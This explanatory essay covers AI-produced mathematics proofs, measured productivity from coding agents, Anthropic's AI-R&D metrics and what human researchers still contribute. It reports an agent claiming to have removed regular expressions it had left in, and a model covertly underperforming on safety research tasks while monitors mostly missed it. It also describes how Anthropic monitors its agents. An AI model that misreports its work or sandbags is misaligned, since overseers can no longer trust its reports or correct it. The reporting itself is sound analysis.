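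The unit distance disproof came before he proposed the test, and he had already counted it among the results that suggested a machine style. The quasi-Riemann proof greatly improved on known results, and other papers already build on it, but specialists describe its ideas as familiar. The Unique Games proof has an unfamiliar central idea, but Moshkovitz called the code "alien craziness", which is far from beautiful and natural in hindsight.

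A less discussed result from October may come closer. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps. Over several decades, researchers had reduced the exponent to about 2.37, but recent improvements had changed only the later decimal places. The model reduced it to 9/4, or 2.25, and Aaronson says it used a completely different approach. For tables with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, the new method needs about a third as many steps as the previous best. The result meets two of Gowers's conditions, since the improvement is large and the method was unexpected. Two months is too short a time to tell whether the approach will come to seem natural and solve other problems.

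It is therefore too early to say that a model has produced a proof comparable to the cap-set proof, but the autumn results make it much harder to argue that models succeed only by luck with known techniques.

### The problems came from people

People had posed all these problems, and solutions to them could be verified. Both conditions help a model a lot. Erdős had already decided that unit distances were worth studying, and his conjecture gave the model a precise statement to prove or disprove. A model can use Lean to check a proof, but it has no similar program for judging whether a new question is worth ten years of other people's time.

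In the First Proof project, mathematicians set AI systems questions from their own unpublished research, which avoids the worry that the answers are already online. But its organisers acknowledged in June 2026 that they had no way to test whether AI can make good conjectures, definitions and frameworks. The difficulty is that a program can produce a million correct equations in a second, and almost none of them are interesting. The Unique Games Conjecture became important because it turned out to explain why many apparently separate problems are hard, and researchers took years to work that out. A tester who wanted to grade a model's conjecture immediately would have to rely on experts' opinions, which were inconsistent in Hall and Myers's study.

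Proofs provide some indirect evidence about definitions. For the Unique Games proof, the model had to invent a new mathematical object, a code, but the conjecture had already fixed its purpose. Many definitions that changed mathematics came from people who weren't trying to solve a stated problem, or who decided that everyone had been working on the wrong one.

The proofs also don't change the basic assumptions of mathematics. A solution to the Riemann hypothesis has to start from the accepted axioms and can't add new ones. So none of these results could be a jump in Zahavy's strict sense, and his claim about bodies covers only the physical sciences anyway. But they do refute a broader claim that many people draw from his paper, that language models can't find anything important that people had missed.

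### Correct proofs that nobody understands

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* in September 2026, before the largest of these results. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. In their view, the real goal is understanding, and solving a problem is only a proxy for it.

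The Riemann proof shows what they were worried about. Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist whose techniques contributed to the quasi-Riemann proof, told Quanta Magazine that the purpose of mathematics is to answer the question "why?" and that Alpöge's proof "doesn't answer it at all." Reading its 250,000 pages at 250 a day would take nearly three years. Engineers can have the same difficulty with a large program that passes every test, and unlike a proved theorem, the program may need to be changed.

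People have understood some of the other AI proofs much faster. Sawin improved the unit distance result almost at once. The quasi-Riemann paper is 199 pages long, but number theorists worked out much of it within two weeks. Later in October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. So people can get useful ideas from a machine proof, at least when it is short enough to study.

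The AI proofs are hard to understand partly because they are badly written, which AI can help to fix. Gasarch mentions that Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of the Unique Games paper and got one. Gasarch wonders why OpenAI hadn't done the same. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas in the Riemann proof for themselves.

Models may be able to build on new results without waiting for mathematicians. Four other papers in the October release cite the quasi-Riemann result. Another, on whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new theorems from the release. Aaronson wants human understanding to stay at the centre of mathematics because he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood all 372 papers could do many new things with them. But he adds that this reason doesn't apply to anyone willing to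 leave understanding and using the ideas to AI as well.

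## Measured use of agents in software and AI development

To find out whether agents help a company get more done, researchers need to know how long the same work would have taken without them, but few teams do the same project twice. Published figures on engineers who use AI range from a 19% slowdown to a 45-fold increase in daily code. The figures differ because they measure different things and because the tools changed a great deal between early 2025 and late 2026.

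### Developers who felt faster but worked more slowly

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks on their own projects, each small enough to finish in an hour or two. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools such as Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant. Developers therefore couldn't save AI for the tasks that suited it, so any large difference in average time should have come from the tools.

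The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). But they believed AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026). They knew their projects well, which probably left less for AI to contribute.

The slowdown result is out of date because it describes the tools of early 2025. But it still matters that the developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed, because much of the later evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

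### When developers won't work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. By then, many open-source developers used agents such as Claude Code and Codex. With AI, tasks took the original developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the trial does not establish that AI made either group faster.

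METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Leaving out a few such tasks can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has nine four-hour tasks that AI shortens by 4%, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. Across all ten tasks, AI saves 35% of the total time. If the developer withholds the long task, the trial records a saving of 4%.

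METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some people who might have accepted the inconvenience. Agents made time harder to record, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. If someone supervises three agents for an hour, it's unclear how much of that hour to count toward each task. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. It has proposed other designs, including shorter and more intensive trials.

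An accurate measure of speed can still misstate what people gain, so METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a survey published in May. A developer might use an agent to build an internal chart in ten minutes that would have taken a day by hand. But if nobody would have spent a day on that chart, the team has gained very little. Speed can also understate the benefit when AI lets people take on more valuable work.

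### Counting code at Anthropic

AI companies publish much larger numbers. In a securities filing of October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic is far from typical, since METR estimated in February that Claude Code accounted for about 4% of all changes saved on GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

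Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, traces the earlier part of this growth. Code per engineer stayed level from 2021 to 2024, then began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. It rose faster in 2026 as models worked unattended for longer, and by the second quarter the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

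The later figure shows more clearly why the amount of code is a poor measure of progress. By that measure, Anthropic's engineers became more than five times as productive from one quarter to the next. The two figures may not count exactly the same thing, but the usefulness of the engineers' work could not plausibly have grown that much.

Agents can write more code without making more progress. An agent that fixes the empty-search bug in five places writes more lines than one that fixes the shared function, but leaves a worse program. Agents also make it easy to write tests, one-off scripts and experiments that a team soon throws away. For this reason, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has argued that AI could write 90% of the code while making engineers less than twice as productive.

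For example, an engineer might still write 100 lines of code a day while Claude adds 900. Claude then writes 90% of the code, and the total is ten times what it was. If Claude's 900 lines are worth only as much as 50 of the engineer's, the engineer's useful output has risen by half.

The filing's two figures are also hard to combine. If both counted lines of code and Claude wrote exactly 90% of them, engineers would still be typing 4.5 times as much code themselves as in 2024. Claude's share is probably closer to 98%, or else the figures count different things.

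### From more code to more research

In July, METR (2026) published a note by Thomas Kwa on what eight times as much code would imply for a researcher's overall output. Kwa generously assumed that each line of code was worth as much as before.

If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and every project needs the same amount of code and the same amount of other work, then even instant coding would let them complete only twice as many projects, which would need only twice as much code. Under these assumptions, an eightfold rise in code would mean that most of the extra code is surplus.

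Economists often use a looser model, called Cobb-Douglas, in which more of one input can partly make up for less of another:

output = C^β × N^(1−β),

where C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that went into coding. With β at 0.5, eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The filing's figure of 45 would make it 6.7.

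Kwa concluded that coding agents had probably more than doubled researchers' output, but said that others at METR disagreed. The weak point is the assumption about the value of each line of code, since Anthropic itself rejects it. One reader suggested that developers now try out more product ideas in code because doing so takes little effort, but find good ones about as often as before. In that case, the amount of code would grow much faster than the results the company wanted from it.

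### What it means for Claude to lead the work

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offered a measure less dependent on code. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

The rating uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, no human involvement. At the levels between, AI assists, collaborates or leads. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while people only supervise. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then researched how staff carried out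 each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model assigned the level.

On these ratings, AI at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work that Anthropic measured. None of the work was fully autonomous, because people at least supervised all of it.

Using Claude as both researcher and judge is an obvious weakness. Models can judge AI work leniently, as Bao and colleagues found with scientific hypotheses, and a separate copy of Claude may share the first one's blind spots. Human ratings would have problems too. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey in its February risk report, and METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how badly people judge such things.

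The rise from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how quickly Claude improved. If many tasks were just short of the "leads" level in February, a modest improvement could have moved all of them past it by August. An average of the levels would have risen more smoothly.

The percentage also does not show who makes the important decisions. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the shift to AI leadership as AI making more consequential choices, such as the direction of research. But a person who chooses a project's direction and then supervises a hundred delegated tasks could influence the outcome more than all the work that Claude led.

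Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from customers' ordinary use between October 2025 and April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. Experts may give better instructions or choose tasks they can safely hand over, and their knowledge matters in either case.

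### METR's estimate of the pace of progress

METR's assessment of 5 November comes closer to measuring progress, because it is based on the models Anthropic produces instead of the work that goes into them. It is also the closest look an outside group has published at how much AI speeds up a leading laboratory. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most such information had come from the companies themselves. METR runs on donations and took no payment from Anthropic, although it received free tokens.

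METR's team spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about fifteen staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

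The estimate is based largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The direction of the change therefore seems fairly certain, but the factor may not be exactly two.

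METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration in Anthropic's model improvement. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI help accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without that help. METR thinks other causes probably contributed to the speed-up of late 2025.

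The assessment also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". This fits the rating exercise, in which Claude led a quarter of the work but did none of it entirely alone. In TasteVal, the best models needed less compute than experts to reach the same result, which suggests one way AI could still speed up research.

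Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company told METR that it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which kinds of evidence were missing. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

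METR's access exposed one difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it believed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report in August described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

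The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it mattered for Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How the human share limits the whole

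Suppose a project takes a team 100 hours. Agents take over 80 of those hours and do that work ten times faster, in eight hours, while people still need 20 hours for the rest. The project now takes 28 hours, so the whole is about 3.6 times faster, not ten. In general, if agents speed up a share a of the work by a factor k, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − a) + a/k).

Engineers know this as Amdahl's law.

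| Share that stays human | Speed-up of the rest | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| 20% | 20 times | 4.2 times |
| 20% | no limit | 5 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 5.3 times |

Halving the human share therefore helps more than making the agents infinitely fast. In most software companies the human share is larger than in this example. Dubach puts coding at 25% to 35% of software work, so even an agent that wrote all the code instantly would make the whole job only 1.3 to 1.5 times faster. The rest of the time goes on tasks like agreeing what to build and reviewing the result. Agents can help with some of those too, which is why the figures for Anthropic could be higher.

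The same formula helps interpret Anthropic's 26%. If the work Claude now leads used to take 26% of staff time and now took none, the company would work 1.35 times as fast. Doubling its speed would require large gains in the work people still lead.

Research is also limited by the computing time experiments need. If a researcher takes a day to design an experiment that then runs for five days, designing it five times faster reduces the total from 6 days to 5.2. Anthropic estimated that AI would need to raise its employees' productivity about ten times more than it had observed before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that progress would double if employees worked about five times faster.

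METR's later estimate is easier to reconcile with the Redwood guess. If progress has doubled mostly because of AI, either a smaller gain in productivity was enough or AI speeds up research in ways that employee productivity doesn't capture. But the evidence that could settle this is largely redacted.

Amdahl's law limits the speedup only while the human share of the work stays fixed. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. That estimate relies on a single year at one company, with plausible factors as low as 1.1, and assumes that the hardest decisions will be as easy to hand over to AI as coding was. Anthropic's ratings show the human share shrinking quickly, but they can't show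 whether the last part will be as easy to hand over.

### The cost of checking delegated work

The work humans still do includes reviewing what agents produce, and this reviewing tends to grow as people delegate more. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had underperformed on some safety research tasks without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this.

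People can't read everything that Anthropic's agents do. The agents made more than a billion decisions in August, according to IT之家. A monitoring system that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 records of finished work each week for further checks, but only about 50 reach a human reviewer. The first system looks for dangerous actions, so it isn't designed to stop an agent from running a bad experiment.

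Teams can review a single project much more closely and still save time. If people spent ten hours checking the agents' work in the 100-hour example, the project would take 38 hours instead of 28, and the speed-up would fall from 3.6 to 2.6. Checking would have to take 72 hours to cancel the time saved.

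## What engineers and scientists say humans still contribute

Engineers and scientists who work with agents say they still check the work, decide what to build or study, supply knowledge that nobody wrote down, choose a design, and stop an agent that has taken a wrong approach. Their reports contain detail that counts of code miss, but they go out of date quickly because each one describes the models of a particular month.

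### Deciding what is wanted

In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer* (January 2026), the software engineer Edward Yang, writing as ezyang, distinguishes a helpful assistant, which follows instructions, from a senior engineer, who works out what a project needs from its circumstances, even if nobody has asked for it. He gives the example of asking an agent for a simple calculator. Someone who asks for this usually wants a short program and would be baffled if the agent also built a test suite, crash reporting and usage tracking. But if they planned to release the calculator to the public, leaving out the tests would be negligent.

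Yang doesn't say which version of Claude he means, but Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, had a time horizon of about five hours. Part of the gap he describes comes from what people expect of agents. A senior engineer hired to lead a big project would begin by reading code, asking questions and doing small tasks, but most users would be surprised if a coding agent began by asking about other teams' priorities.

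People also tend to tell agents what a program should do but not how well it should do it, according to *Why Software Automation Is Hard*, a 2026 post by a programmer with nearly 15 years' experience who has used Claude Code since the release of Opus 4.5. In the empty-search bug, the developer said what an empty search should print, but not how much slower other searches could become or whether the message had to work with a screen reader. An experienced colleague would often settle such questions without asking.

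The post argues that agents have to make assumptions to be useful, even though they could ask the developer instead. Suppose a task involves 40 unstated choices, and the agent guesses each one correctly 95% of the time. It will get about two of them wrong. Asking about all 40, at two minutes each, would take 80 minutes of the developer's time. The post calls this a trade-off with no perfect solution, but a better agent that could tell which five guesses were doubtful could ask only about those, which would take ten minutes.

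Faster agents also give people more decisions to make. If a team releases ten features a month instead of two, and customers comment no more than before, the team gets a fifth as much feedback on each feature. For this reason, according to the post, a company that develops software five times faster probably would not earn close to five times as much.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

*Why Software Automation Is Hard* mainly argues that experienced workers can't put everything they know into a prompt. A programmer may leave one part of a program alone because all three attempts to change it went badly wrong, or avoid a useful change because another team strongly objects to it. People often use such knowledge without noticing. Writing it all down would take millions of words and would still miss whatever they had never consciously thought about, and the words might mean something different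 to the model.

Code shows what a program does, but often not why someone chose that method, what managers agreed in a meeting or which changes are coming. An agent might allow only one address per customer, which works today, even though everyone on the team knows the company will soon sell to firms with several offices.

This argument is strongest for knowledge that nobody recorded. An agent could find much of the rest by searching old messages and the code's history. It needs only what bears on the current task, though nobody may know in advance which part that is. The post explains how missing knowledge can spoil an agent's work, a familiar kind of failure, but doesn't measure how often this happens.

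People can lose this advantage too, because they gain it mostly by working on the code. The post's author worries about engineers who read an agent's plausible explanation, approve the change and move on. The author has also felt the "brain fog" that others report when they have to solve a problem without an agent. A team that delegates nearly everything may eventually know little more about its program than its agents do.

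### Agents that learn on the job

Yang considers three ways for an agent to get this background. Developers could describe the project's circumstances in the prompt, but they would have to repeat this for every project. They could tell the agent how to find things out, although it would have to talk to people for some of the answers. Or the model could keep learning after its release, which researchers call continual learning. Such an agent would slowly build up the background that a human engineer has by reading code, talking to colleagues and completing projects.

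*Why Software Automation Is Hard* accepts that agents may eventually draw on a company's entire record of messages, documents and earlier agents' reasoning. A fleet of agents might also rewrite a badly designed program overnight, which would make past mistakes easier to fix. New companies could help by recording their decisions from the start in a form that agents can use.

This is a convincing reply to the claim that agents can never have such knowledge. New employees also lack it at first and gain it on the job. A company might also be able to copy what one agent had learned to all its others, which it can't do with people. But some lessons would take an agent as long as they take a person. As Yang points out, nobody can learn from releasing a feature until they have released it, and a fault in the end-of-year accounts appears only once a year.

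Yang expected agents to stop following METR's trend once tasks required more background than a harness could supply. The time horizons METR measures have kept growing since January, but its tasks come with clear instructions, so they don't test his prediction.

### Choosing a design and spotting a bad one

*Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, a February 2026 diary from New York University, describes 14 days of work, at least 15 hours a day. The writer mainly used Claude Opus 4.5, and occasionally OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to write a program that analyses projects in a specialised programming language.

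The program had to decide whether each word was a variable, a theorem or a definition. The agent tried to do this with regular expressions, which match patterns of characters and can't reliably tell the three apart. It recognised that they weren't enough, but added rules of thumb, such as treating every word shorter than three characters as a variable. The diarist began stopping the agent whenever a regular expression appeared. When told to remove them all, the agent left some in but reported that they were gone. Even when it could identify the root cause of a bug, it often said a proper repair was a lot of work and chose the simplest fix.

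The diarist noticed that the approach was wrong and outlined a better design. The agent then did most of the writing, quickly and as intended. The diarist also had to direct the checking. If an agent knew what might be wrong, it would make about 100 tool requests to compare one long input with its output. When given many pairs at once, it soon stopped inspecting them individually.

Some of these problems are probably specific to the agents of early 2026. The agents often forgot a file of written specifications and didn't save their tests unless told to, but a harness could make them use the file and save the tests. The diarist also admits not trying features that might have helped. People may be needed for longer to choose between a patch and a redesign, because the right choice depends on how the program will be used. A patch is fine in a script that someone will run once, but the agent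 may not know whether the script will be reused.

The diarist estimates that the coding would have taken about a month without agents. That estimate may be unreliable, since developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. The diary also can't show which interventions were necessary. If the diarist had let the agent finish and then asked for a redesign, the result might have been just as good, or much worse.

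### When the model supplies the main idea

Some mathematicians now say their part in a result was small. In May 2026, Gowers reported in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* that the model had produced PhD-level research with no mathematical input from him.

He took the problem from a paper by Mel Nathanson about sumsets. The sumset of a set of whole numbers contains every sum of two of its members, including a member added to itself. For {0, 1, 3}, the sumset is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6}, which has six members. Nathanson had shown that sets of k numbers, none larger than 2^k − 1, can produce every possible size of sumset, and asked whether smaller numbers would work. The model took 17 minutes to find a construction in which the largest number grows only in proportion to k².

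Gowers then asked about sums of more than two members. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had worked out which sizes are possible for large sets. His constructions used sequences such as 1, 4, 16 and 64, in which four copies of one number add up to the next. Such relations help to control the size of the sumset, but the twentieth number in the sequence is already about 275 billion. The model instead chose numbers u₁ to u_r with no short relations among them, and added a multiple of each:

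{u₁, …, u_r, mu₁, …, mu_r}.

If m is 4, four copies of u₁ add up to 4u₁, and the same holds for the others. This gives about half as many relations as Rajagopal's sequences, which is enough. The largest number now grows as a fixed power of the set's size instead of exponentially.

Rajagopal called the idea "original and clever" and said he would have been proud to find it after a week or two. The model found it in less than an hour. Gowers had not contributed much, but Nathanson had asked the question and Rajagopal had built the framework. Rajagopal says he also asked the model, through Gowers, whether much smaller numbers could have sumsets like those of his sequences. He had no idea whether they could, but his question gave the model a precise target. He later judged its proof almost certainly correct.

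People contributed less to the ideas in a November result on minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. The best earlier methods took time proportional to the size of the network if they made random choices, but without randomness they were slower by a factor that grows extremely slowly. Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) removed that factor in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, settling a question that had been open for decades. Aaronson mentions that Moshkovitz had spent about two years on the problem. According to the three researchers' account, which Aaronson quotes, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and the researchers verified the argument,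 then simplified and clarified it.

That is real work, since other AI proofs from the autumn were very hard to read, but it begins after the discovery. The two cases involve different problems and different models, so we can't use them to measure how fast the human share is shrinking. People are also more likely to write about a striking success than about a session in which the model found nothing.

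### A smaller gain in everyday research

Pixton (2026), in *Large Language Models in Math*, estimated in August that language models had sped up his research by no more than about 15%. He doesn't say which models he used. They save him time on code, diagrams and literature searches, but those were never a large part of his work. His progress is limited mainly by his own understanding, which depends largely on how long he has spent thinking about the mathematics.

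Pixton finds models good at catching mistakes in his reasoning, but poor at explaining papers and not particularly useful for solving his problems. In one case, a model produced a proof with four main steps. The first included a small observation that he had missed. The other three relied on believable claims with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent a few days trying to understand and repair them, then gave up and found a better argument himself.

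Pixton often wants to "come up with a good formula for X", so someone has to judge which formulas are good, whereas Nathanson's question in Gowers's trial had a definite answer. Gowers also wonders how models would do in fields where mathematicians start from a set of ideas and see where they lead, because that requires a sense of which observations are interesting.

Pixton wants to understand the mathematics himself, so even a correct proof from a better model would still leave him most of that work. His 15% figure is therefore weak evidence about what models can solve, and more capable models have appeared since August.

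### Surveys and records of use

For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. About 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as running experiments or collecting data.

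A growing backlog of hypotheses makes it more important to choose well. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month, and AI raises the number it produces from ten to fifteen. After a year, 60 will be waiting. Someone has to decide which to test, and whether to prefer a safe, minor result or an uncertain but valuable one. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that Codreanu thinks AI can help with this choice. But he also said the study hadn't examined the quality of the hypotheses, so we don't know how many are worth testing. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

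Peter Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of the scientists who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. He adds that the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted too many frequent users of AI.

Records of how people use AI provide a partial check on what they say they contribute. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. In about 35% of the messages about research ideas, the scientist supplied a specific question, and in 36% they asked the model to refine an existing idea, according to the Chinese technology site 智东西. In another 23%, they asked it to propose questions. Scientists therefore provided the starting point in about seven in ten of these messages.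 They followed up on the model's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request required greater expertise.

These records also have gaps. Software classified the messages and nobody read them, and the participants were already interested in AI, as 许 (2026) notes in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*. A scientist who didn't send a follow-up message may still have checked the answer in a laboratory. All three researchers work for OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, and several of Codreanu's colleagues work for Google.

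Neither surveys nor logs can show whether a human contribution was necessary. A log may record that a scientist corrected the model, but not whether the model would have found the mistake by itself. People may also overlook their most useful contributions, since they often use unwritten knowledge without noticing it. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same projects with and without an expert who is allowed to step in, then asking other experts to judge the results without knowing which projects had an expert's help available.

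### Checking and responsibility

In November 2026, the research institute Ai2 published *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists. Many liked the idea of handing large datasets, coding, record-keeping and administration to AI agents, but wanted ways to check the results.

Ai2 concludes that, beyond an agent's final answer, researchers may need to know which sources it left out, whether it used the requested method and which files it opened. A literature review can mislead readers if it omits studies that disagree with its conclusions, even when every sentence in it is accurate.

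Unlike the other contributions, responsibility doesn't depend on who is better at the task. If an agent exposes confidential patient data, the scientist who delegated the analysis still has to answer for it. A more capable agent would make fewer such mistakes, but the scientist would still be responsible for them.

Some scientists also worried about losing the ability to check AI's work. One early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach. Another interviewee asked whether a correct result was good enough if the researcher had learned nothing from producing it.

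Ai2's 17 interviews can show what kinds of concerns scientists have, but not how common those concerns are. If three of 17 randomly chosen scientists raised a point, the true share could be from about 4% to 43%. Ai2 also found its interviewees through a network from its earlier surveys, rather than choosing them at random.

### Whether people should keep choosing

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) assume for the sake of argument that AI does the central work of science better than people, with fewer errors, less bias and less effort. They argue that people should still choose the questions and judge what the answers mean. This is a claim about what people should do, and it would hold even if AI did both better.

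The paper starts from the view that one indispensable aim of science is lasting human understanding, shared by a community and serving human purposes, and derives two conditions for delegating a task to AI. First, the scientific community must still be able to explain, defend and challenge the resulting claims, and must keep the skills to do so. Second, accountable people must decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human purposes. AI may propose thousands of questions, but a named researcher must give reasons for pursuing one and have real authority to reject the others.

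Heidari and Mohseni argue against letting AI choose research questions, though they accept that an AI that understood human values perfectly might choose better ones than any committee. They compare the choice to an election. Even if a computer could predict the winner with certainty, announcing the prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. The comparison is less persuasive for science as it works now, since the people affected by research have little part in choosing it. Heidari and Mohseni reply that this is a reason to include more people, not to hand the choice to AI.

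People could also die if human direction delayed a cure. They would allow doctors to use a treatment that works in trials before anyone can explain it, as doctors did with general anaesthetics for more than a century and still do with lithium. The scientific record would list such a finding as verified but not yet understood. By this standard, the main result of Gowers's trial is understood, because Rajagopal can explain why the construction works. When the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, it was verified but not yet understood.

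Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that resources used to understand results that already work can't be used to find new ones. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on one's values, so someone who cares only about cures could accept all their facts and still reject their conclusion. Their argument is also no reason to expect that agents will remain worse than people at choosing questions.
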